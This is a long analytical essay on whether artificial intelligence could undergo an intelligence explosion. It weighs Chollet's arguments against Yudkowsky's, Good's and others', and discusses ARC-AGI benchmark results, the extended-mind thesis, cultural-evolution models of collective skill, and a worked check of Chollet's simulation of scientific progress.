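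Solomonoff induction is at the top of Yudkowsky's ordering. It is named after Ray Solomonoff, who also described the speed explosion. It considers every computer program that could have produced the flips so far. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and is dropped as soon as it gets a flip wrong. The prediction for the next flip is the weighted vote of the remaining programs. If some program of length L produces the whole sequence, the total loss can never exceed L bits, however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because it would have to determine the behaviour of infinitely many programs, some of which never halt.

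In this ordering, "more general" means doing well in a wider range of the environments that the real world is likely to contain. People rank above Laplace's rule and below Solomonoff induction, so machines could be more general than people. The ordering is informal and doesn't measure how much practical power each step up would bring, but it is enough to answer the claim that generality has no meaning.

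### Chollet's definition of 2019

Two years after the essay, Chollet himself moved from a flat denial of general intelligence to a matter of degree. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of three other things: the system's *priors*, meaning the knowledge built into it; its *experience*; and the *difficulty of generalisation*, meaning how far the tasks differ from anything it has prepared for. Leaving out the technical detail, the measure is the average over tasks of

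(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (priors + experience).

Suppose two programs with the same priors, worth 10 units, reach the same level at a new game, one after 90 units of experience and the other after 10. The denominators, priors plus experience, are 100 and 20, so the second program is five times as intelligent at that game. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or by writing the answers into the program. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

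This definition is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it requires success on a range of tasks, not on all possible ones. A system becomes more general as the range widens. Chollet called human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that people solve a specific class of problems that is very broad in practice. By 2019 they no longer disagreed about whether generality comes in degrees, though they still expect different things from self-improving machines.

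### The case that people are specialised

Other researchers reject the word "general" altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people mistake their own abilities for general ones because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. They say he is not good at chess compared with a modern chess program, only much better than other humans, who are all bad at it. Evolution shaped people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and seeing, and left them poor at many others.

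Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply is true, but it has the same weakness as Chollet's use of the theorem, because nearly all possible problems are noise and being unable to solve them is no handicap.

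They also argue that a learner with finite energy cannot spread it over infinitely many tasks, since each task's share would approach zero. This would be decisive if every task required separate effort, but many tasks share parts. A student who learns algebra can use it in both physics and accounting. How much a narrow system gains over a broad one therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which has to be measured and can't be deduced from finite energy.

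Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of general intelligence. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything important that they do, and could also fill gaps where people have no ability. They would judge it by how fast it learns new tasks. This system would be hardly less alarming than a general one, because AI research is among the important things people do, and the system could learn to do it better than they can. Good's argument depends on a machine that outdoes people at designing machines, and a machine could do that without being able to solve every possible problem, or even play chess. If people are specialised, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, that does not weaken the forecast of an explosion. It even suggests that machines have a lot of room above the human level in fields for which evolution did not prepare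 people.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet built the ARC puzzles to test intelligence as he defines it, by giving the solver tasks it cannot have practised. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, requires the solver to combine several known ideas in a new way. When The Decoder reported on Chollet's views in 2025, the best reasoning models scored 1 to 2 percent on it.

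ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore the game, build a model of how it works, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The tests are meant to measure how far AI still falls short of that.

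When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading AI models scored below 1 percent on it. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 percent on the standard harness and 97.5 percent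 with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's software let it keep its reasoning.

These results undercut the observation in Chollet's 2017 essay. The AI systems he could cite at the time each did one thing, such as playing Go or classifying images. A single model can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, write software and prove theorems. It is still not universal, but Chollet's description of AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" no longer fits it.

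It is harder to tell whether the scores show *intelligence* by Chollet's definition, because they do not measure everything in his formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which captures some of the experience a player needs within a game. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. But the score leaves out the experience the model had already gained from training on a vast amount of text. Human testers also have years of prior experience, plus whatever evolution built in, and nobody knows how to measure the two histories on one scale.

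The separate ARC Prize competitions on Kaggle give some idea of how much prior training matters, since entrants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games only by testing guesses in short bursts of moves and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, without any training of the model's parameters on the test games. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. That model is more than two thousand times smaller than the one Frieder started from, so the gap reflects size as well as training.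 Even so, it solved about a third of puzzles that nearly every system had failed a year or so earlier, without a large language model's prior training.

ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027. Faisal says it will require new ideas, whereas the earlier tests could be passed by applying known ones well.

### An upper bound on learning efficiency

In spring 2026 Chollet used his definition to make a new argument against runaway intelligence. In a post, he compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, and claimed that "at some point it's already pretty damn spherical" and further improvement is marginal. Towell, who writes about AI on a personal blog, quotes the post and takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to the limit.

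There is good reason to think a limit exists. If intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns experience into skill, no learner can extract more than its experience contains. The coin table shows such a limit. When a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time at random, a predictor that knows this in advance still needs 841 bits for the 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule needs 846, so even a perfect replacement would need only five fewer. An AI with "10,000 IQ", Chollet's example of the mistake, makes no sense on a scale with such a limit.

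How much the limit matters depends on how close people are to it. If they learn at 90 percent of the greatest possible efficiency, a perfect learner would need only a tenth less experience than they do, but if they learn at 1 percent, it would need only a hundredth as much. Towell cites human scores on the ARC puzzles as evidence that people are near the limit. This evidence is weak because the designers of ARC-AGI-3 calibrated its games by testing them on people, so a high human score shows that the games suit people, not that people learn almost perfectly. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester, which suggests that people are not near the limit, at least in those games.

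A learner may also be close to the limit on some problems and far from it on others. Laplace's rule loses 1,005 bits on the alternating coin, while an attentive person loses about 34. Towell makes this objection to Chollet's ball, suggesting that human minds may be round in the directions that evolution tested and flat in the rest. He goes too far in saying that the no-free-lunch theorem *guarantees* the flat parts. The theorem concerns an average over all possible problems, most of them noise, so it doesn't establish whether people are poor learners on problems that actually arise. Chess is better evidence because people are so much worse at it than programs, though Chollet could answer that the programs win by calculating quickly and not by learning efficiently.

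Chollet's argument leaves out speed, memory and the number of copies, none of which is limited by an upper bound on learning efficiency. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but thought a hundred times faster could do a century's thinking in a year. Chollet treats these advantages as separate from intelligence and says that people can mostly get them too, through external tools.

Towell considers this the weakest point in the argument. A notebook can hold any number of items, but its owner can still think about only a few at a time. Towell puts the number at about seven and concludes that a person with perfect records would never see a pattern that involves 500 variables and leaves no trace in any seven of them. This is too strong. Suppose 500 binary digits are random except that the number of ones is always even. Any seven of the digits look random, but a person with a pencil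 can check the pattern by noting after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Tools do help people handle patterns that don't fit in their heads. But Towell has a point, because finding such a pattern without knowing what to look for is much harder.

His own example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on many parts that all affect one another, and people had not solved the problem in decades of work with notebooks and supercomputers. AlphaFold did, although Towell says that no human can follow how it reaches its predictions. Chollet could count this as a success for external tools, since people built AlphaFold and biologists use its results. But someone using a notebook still does the thinking, while AlphaFold does the part that people could not do. If tools like AlphaFold count as part of human intelligence,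 so would a program that designs better programs, and the limit on how efficiently a human brain learns would not slow it down.

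## Intelligence held in tools, culture and groups

Chollet counts people's tools as part of their intelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people who take notes or write a computer program are moving some of their thinking outside their heads. On this view, civilisation is a problem-solving system that runs on a network of brains, books, computers and institutions, and it can handle problems far too large for one person. He called science superhuman in this sense. Science also improves itself, because it leads to technology that gives scientists better computers and instruments. So for Chollet, civilisation has been recursively improving itself for a long time.

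### No single brain has done it

In his 2017 essay, parts of which Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) reproduces, Chollet turned this view into an argument against the seed AI:

1. Billions of people have lived, and none of them has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. So one human brain cannot do it in one lifetime.
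3. Civilisation, with its billions of brains and its accumulated tools, may eventually do it.
4. A superhuman AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, as each person is now.
5. So no single AI will design an AI greater than itself.

Chollet calls the second step "a purely empirical statement", but the evidence from "billions" of people is weaker than it seems, because almost none of them tried and nobody had an electronic computer to try with until the 1940s. In 1900, someone could have used the same evidence to argue that nobody would ever build an aeroplane. The second step is still probably true, since nobody could make even a modern computer chip alone.

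The fourth step is harder to accept, because it assumes that an AI would relate to civilisation as one person does. In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky states the general rule that would justify this assumption: once civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He says that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, already refuted this rule. Chollet could answer that civilisation built Deep Blue, but his conclusion is about what an AI can do once it exists, and Deep Blue could beat the best player that centuries of human chess had produced.

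Chollet's argument exposes a gap in Good's, which compares the machine with any one person. If thousands of researchers design AI together, sharing code, data and chip factories, a machine could surpass each of them and still do less than all of them combined. The first machine would then have to match a whole field before it could take over the work. How much this delays an explosion depends on copying. The machine's owner could run as many copies as the available chips allow and, if the copies worked well together, would soon have the equivalent of a whole field.

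### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known philosophical case for treating tools as part of a mind. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process people would call thinking if it happened inside the head should also count as thinking when part of it happens outside.

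Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds the same address, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If he had written 51st Street in the notebook, he would have gone to the wrong place, even with nothing different inside his body.

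Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock this view with a question: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They attribute to Clark the answer that a mathematician was using it. They object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it, just as the nerve that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle but is not part of it. To show that a notebook belongs to Otto's mind, Clark would need an account of what makes any process cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that cognition requires states whose meaning does not come from convention. On their account, Inga's memory meets this requirement, but the words in a notebook do not, because their meaning depends on people agreeing on it.

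Adams and Aizawa also make an empirical argument that brains must process information differently from phones, cameras and DVD players, because brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while these devices cannot. Machines now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could reply that machines do them in a different way, but it has become harder to distinguish brains from machines by what only brains can do.

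The dispute over growth does not depend on whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. If it is only a tool, Otto still cannot find the museum without it, and Chollet's argument requires only that dependence. If it is part of his mind, then replacing it with a searchable database improves his mind in an afternoon without changing his brain. On the extended mind view, more parts of a mind can be improved, and some are easier to improve than a brain.

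### Toddlers and apes

Experiments can test whether culture explains much of what people can do. For *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests covered physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others covered social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a pointing finger or working out what someone was trying to do.

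| Group | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

In one of the social tests in *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), an experimenter showed children and apes how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the experimenter, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

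Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people differ from other apes mainly in social skills that appear early and let children learn what their group already knows. If they are right, a small advantage in learning from others could grow, through schooling and accumulated culture, into the large difference between chimpanzee and human tools. This would explain why chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn what human children learn there.

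The study does not establish that human brains have no other advantage. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gives the chimpanzees' average age as ten, so the experiment compared toddlers with apes that were much closer to adulthood. A tie between them is little evidence of how adults would compare. The tests may also be too coarse. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons took the same tests and scored much like the apes, despite having far smaller brains.

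Evidence from orangutans also suggests that culture can lead to better brains. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones and so have more chances to learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested both species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found the Sumatrans better at solving problems. They suggest that where there is more to learn from others, natural selection favours individuals who are better at learning in general. If they are right, brains and culture improved together. That would fit Chollet's claim that intelligence grows only when mind and environment develop together, but not his claim that the brain has stopped mattering.

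### How population could affect skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put the idea of a collective brain into mathematical form in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, N learners in each generation all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them fall short, and they fall further short when the skill is harder. A few do better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake. If α measures the typical loss in copying and β measures how widely the results vary, average skill changes in each generation by

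Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The formula assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. It contains a logarithm because the best of N attempts then improves by the same amount each time N doubles.

If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of about 616 people keeps its average skill constant. A group of 100 loses 1.8 units per generation, a group of 10,000 gains 2.8, and a group of 100,000 gains 5.1. Every tenfold increase in population adds 2.3 units to the gain. The logarithm of population therefore determines how fast skill rises or falls, not its level. A group of constant size above the threshold gains the same amount every generation, which is linear growth. If its population grows exponentially, the gain increases by a fixed amount each generation, so skill accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential.

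Henrich's main case was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had one of the simplest toolkits that European visitors recorded anywhere. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites, but both disappear several thousand years before European contact. Henrich argues that the islanders had once belonged to a much larger network of people who learned from one another, and that after the separation they were too few to keep up the hardest skills. On this account, they could have lost those skills without being any less intelligent.

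Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same pattern in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of fishing and other marine foraging tools that ten island societies used around the time of early European contact. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones, though the relationship is loose. Hawaii, the largest society, had 250 times as many people as Malekula, the smallest (275,000 compared with 1,100), and about five times as many kinds of tools (71 compared with 13). The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than Tikopia, which had 22 kinds and 1,500 people.

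Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that the models rest on unrealistic assumptions, since people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best craftsman in the population. They also cited studies of hunter-gatherers in which environmental risk predicted the size of toolkits but population size did not. The Oceanic islanders farmed, so their case may not apply to hunter-gatherers such as the Tasmanians, who may have given up fishing because other food yielded more for the effort. Henrich and several co-authors replied that a census of one band leaves out the neighbours its members also learn from.

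This criticism weakens the claim that population explains particular episodes in prehistory more than the idea that groups hold knowledge no member could recreate. Few people on either side would expect one islander to reinvent the ocean-going canoe. But the logarithm gives Chollet little support as a law of slow growth, because the evidence for it is mixed and "skill" in the model has no natural unit, so a straight line on one scale could be a curve on another.

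### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with technology. The dispute often conflates the two. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. For example, a person with a laptop can do calculations that Newton could not, without being more intelligent than he was.

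They then argue that machines would surpass human techne gradually, because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. A machine that had overtaken the least capable people would still be far from overtaking the most capable. They conclude that human organisations could keep control of AI during this long transition, and that research should focus on how to do so.

A wide range takes longer to cross than a narrow one at the same speed. But even if the range for techne is ten times as wide, a machine that climbs it a hundred times as fast will cross it in a tenth of the time. Jebari and Lundborg therefore need evidence about speed as well as variation. Their distinction is still useful because it shows how Yudkowsky could be right that human brains differ little from one another and Chollet could also be right that what people can do differs enormously with their tools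 and training.

### Kasparov and the crowd

Yudkowsky does not deny that groups of people achieve more than individuals, but he thinks human brains combine badly. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join, and more than 50,000 people did. Four strong young players recommended moves, members argued about them on a forum, and the team played whichever move received the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky infers that one brain can beat thousands if it is a little more talented and practised than they are, and he suspects this is because speech carries very little information from one brain to another.

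However, the game was hard, and the team played far better than its typical member could have alone, so the crowd did gain something from its numbers. Voting is also only one way to organise a group, and probably a poor one for a game that depends on long plans. The result is good evidence that adding more brains is inefficient, but Kasparov had spent his life learning what earlier players had worked out, so it is no evidence that a brain can do without culture.

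Yudkowsky also replies that people reach their external tools through eyes and fingers, while an AI could have a fast, continuous connection to its own calculators, databases and programs. He asks why a system that contains its tools should progress more slowly if intelligence lies partly in tools. He adds that machines could share knowledge by copying it, whereas each new person needs schooling.

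Current AI models already hold part of the intelligence that Chollet places outside the brain. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe humanity as a superorganism whose intelligence is superhuman because people divide the mental work among themselves. They argue that a language model trained on the writing of millions of people acquires a breadth no individual has. The model still depends on civilisation for its chips, electricity and new data.

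Yudkowsky also writes that, from the outside, it matters little whether a computer system contains a hundred agents or one, provided that the whole pursues goals coherently. Even if Chollet is right that no single AI improves itself, a civilisation of machines could therefore have much the same consequences for people as a single self-improving AI.

### An explosion without a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept nearly everything that Chollet says about the social nature of intelligence, yet they expect an explosion. They think the traditional picture of one titanic mind that improves itself is "almost certainly wrong". In their view human intelligence is already collective, and each earlier leap came from a new way of joining minds together:

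- Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of social groups.
- Language let knowledge build up over generations, so that nobody had to work everything out again.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, but the system worked anyway.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to be the next step in this series. Billions of people would work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents in changing combinations, such as one person directing many agents or one agent serving many people. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each copy a different part, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could create its own group. Intelligence would grow "like a city" and would need similar institutions. They suggest digital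 counterparts of courts and markets, in which AI systems with different roles check one another and people remain involved.

The historical series supports the claim that an explosion would be social, but not that it would be fast. Language and writing changed human life over thousands of years, while Chalmers's definition of an explosion allows only decades. Evans and colleagues use "explosion" to mean a new level of organisation, so they can say that it "is already here". Any reason to expect speed has to come from elsewhere in their essay, above all from agents' ability to copy themselves and recombine, whereas a human society cannot double its number of trained engineers overnight.

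### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues also claim that a society already exists inside individual AI models. They rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them co-wrote. It examined the text that reasoning models write while they work towards an answer, using a survey of such texts and two kinds of experiment.

For the survey, Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked their written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, a disagreement, or an attempt to reconcile two views. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers, and about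 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint, than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base. Both figures are adjusted for reasoning models writing more. The conversational passages were also more common on harder problems.

The researchers next tried to change the conversation to test whether it helps, which a survey cannot show. They took a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which its developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and searched its internal activity for features linked to conversation. One feature became active on words of surprise such as "Oh!". The researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy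 from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and weakening it reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature also helped, but it raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature.

Kim and colleagues also ran training experiments. In one, they rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for correct Countdown answers and a correct format, but not for its style of reasoning. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and its reasoning began to include questions and disagreement with its own earlier suggestions. In another experiment, they first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version of one model had reached about 38 percent accuracy and the monologue version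 28 percent. For a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that a back-and-forth style of reasoning helps small models with number puzzles, but weaker evidence that it helps *because* it is social. The "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem, which a lone thinker can do too. An AI model judged the number of "voices" in each text. On transcripts of real debates, it assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four, but a model's reasoning has no real speakers to check the judgement against. An ordinary model with no special training in dialogue eventually caught up with the one that had it, though it became more conversational along the way.

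Evans and colleagues overstate these results when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard tasks. The experiments that manipulated conversational structure used small models, which solved arithmetic puzzles and, in one case, sorted political headlines into true and false. For large models and hard problems, the evidence is a statistical analysis of which behaviours accompany correct answers.

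If the interpretation is right, it also creates a difficulty for Chollet, who attributes the power of human thought to the exchange between people. Kim and colleagues would have found a useful form of that exchange inside a single model, so reasoning could be entirely social and still take place in one system that a developer can copy and run as fast as the hardware allows.

### The speed of the parts

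Chollet argues that the loop in which civilisation improves itself has been running for a long time, and that better brains will not change it any more than earlier technologies did. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops differ greatly in speed, so the existence of this loop does not show how fast it would run with different parts. A nuclear explosion and the growth of an empire both involve feedback loops, but the explosion takes millionths of a second and the empire's growth takes centuries.

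Henrich's model gives a rough idea of how much the parts could matter if one treats its learners as machines. With α at 7 and β at 1 as before, increasing the number of learners from 10,000 to 100 million raises the gain per generation only about fourfold, from 2.8 to 12. Shortening the cycle could speed up a culture far more. A human generation takes about 25 years. If machines could complete a round of trying, comparing and copying in a week, they would fit 1,300 rounds into that time. Exact copying would also remove the loss α, and with it the danger that a small group forgets what it knew.

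No real group of machines would get the full benefit. Ten thousand identical programs making the same attempt are worth no more than one, so the copies need to try different things, and AI agents do not always work well in teams. Many attempts also need a physical test that takes longer than a week. A civilisation with machines in it might still improve slowly for these reasons, but none of them follows from the claim that intelligence belongs to a whole system. That claim is equally true of a system of people, who take twenty years to raise and train, and a system made mostly of programs. To get from externalism to slow growth, Chollet has to show that some part machines cannot copy or speed up will continue to limit how fast the whole system improves. He looks for evidence of this in the history of science.

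## Chollet's model of why science advances linearly

In his 2012 post, Chollet tried to explain why scientific progress seemed not to have accelerated as its resources grew. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Their computers became about a million times faster after 1960, and each discovery gave later researchers better theories and tools. Yet he judged that physics might have progressed slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years, and that the algorithms available to programmers were only a few times better than in 1960.

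Chollet thinks science advances linearly because discoveries get harder to make. Quantum physicists had made their big discoveries by 1930, he wrote, and information theorists will never surpass the 1948 paper that founded their field. The first researchers make the discoveries that are both easy and important, and their successors work harder for less important ones. This is plausible, but progress is linear only if discoveries get harder at exactly the rate that cancels the growth in resources. Chollet had no data on that rate, so he built a small simulation.

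### A hundred discoveries

In the simulation, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, both random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 points of effort to spend over a career. From the discoveries not yet made, each researcher chooses those with the greatest total impact within those 100 points. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem. A researcher would rather make five discoveries with an impact of 70 and an effort of 20 each than one with an impact of 95 and an effort of 100.

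Chollet averaged 100 trials. The first researcher had a total impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He then reasoned as follows:

1. Each researcher's impact is exponentially smaller than that of the one before.
2. So a field gets exponentially harder as it ages.
3. The resources that society gives to science grow exponentially.
4. The two effects cancel, so progress is linear.

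The simulation does not support step 1, and even if it did, step 4 would not follow.

### Checking the simulation

An exponential decline multiplies a quantity by the same factor at each step. The second researcher's impact was 39 percent of the first's, so on an exponential curve the third's would be about 120. In the simulation it was 246, or 79 percent of the second's.

Chollet did not work out a formula for his simulation, but the set-up allows one. The derivation here, and the figures that follow from it, are an independent check and not part of his post. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, so that each researcher has one unit of effort, and let there be N discoveries. Researchers who want the most impact for their effort will take discoveries roughly in order of impact divided by effort. Suppose they have taken every discovery whose impact is at least c times its effort, where c is 1 or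 more. A discovery with impact u is then gone if its effort was at most u/c. The total effort E and total impact I so far are

E = N ∫½(u/c)² du = N/(6c²) and I = N ∫u(u/c) du = N/(3c),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Eliminating c gives

I = √(2NE/3).

Total impact therefore grows with the square root of total effort. The table converts the results back to Chollet's points.

| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Exponential through his first two figures | Square-root formula |
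|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 801 | 816 |
| Second | 310 | 310 | 338 |
| Third | 246 | 120 | 260 |
| Fourth | not given | 46 | 219 |
| Tenth | not given | 0.2 | 132 |

The formula gives values 2 to 9 percent higher than the simulated figures, partly because it lets researchers make fractions of discoveries and so use all their effort. The curve follows from the rules of the simulation and was not fitted to the results, which matters because three figures alone could not identify a curve.

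The formula holds until c falls to 1, which happens after N/6 researchers, or about 17 when there are 100 discoveries. By then, researchers have made half the discoveries, which account for two-thirds of the total impact. From there, each researcher has about 3 points less impact than the one before, until nothing is left after the fiftieth. So impact per researcher falls first as a power law and then in a straight line, but never exponentially. During the power-law phase, each doubling of total effort multiplies total impact by the same amount (here 1.41).

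Chollet wrote that it makes no real difference whether the pool holds a hundred discoveries or a million, because the number only changes the scale of the graph. He is right about the shape, but nobody can predict when progress will slow without knowing how large the pool is. With a million discoveries, the square-root phase lasts for about 167,000 researchers.

### Harder per discovery or harder per researcher

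Chollet described the growing difficulty in two ways. In one, each discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next by some factor. In the other, the effort stays the same and the impact of each successive discovery shrinks by some factor. He called the two descriptions "strictly equivalent", but they have very different consequences.

Suppose the factor is 2. If each discovery takes twice the effort of the last, the efforts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a total effort of 1,023 produces ten discoveries of equal impact. Doubling the total effort always produces about one more. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and exponentially growing effort produces linear progress, as Chollet claims. If instead each discovery takes the same effort but has half the impact of the last, the impacts are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A total effort of 1,023 then produces 1,023 discoveries, but their combined impact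 is less than 2 and would stay below 2 however much more work was done.

The next table compares these two rules with the square-root rule that the simulation follows, for a field with a very large pool. It sets the first researcher's impact at 1 and counts partial discoveries.

| Researchers so far | Square-root rule | Effort doubles with each discovery | Impact halves with each discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
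| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | just under 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10.0 | just under 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 13.3 | just under 2 |

If the cumulative number of researchers grows tenfold every 50 years, each row comes 50 years after the one above it. Under the square-root rule, knowledge then grows exponentially, multiplying by 3.2 every 50 years. If effort doubles with each discovery, knowledge soon grows linearly, by about 3.3 units every 50 years. If impact halves with each discovery, progress nearly stops within the first 50 years. Chollet needs the rule in which effort doubles, but his simulation produced the square-root rule, and his step 1 describes the rule in which impact halves.

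The difference also shows up in Chollet's own example. If knowledge of physics stood at 100 in 1890, the square-root rule would put it at 316 in 1940 and 1,000 in 1990. The increase from 1940 to 1990 would be only 3.2-fold, which is consistent with his remark that physics did not become 50 times better in that period. But the rule also implies that physicists made more than three times as much progress in those 50 years as in the 50 before, whereas Chollet thought they might have made slightly less.

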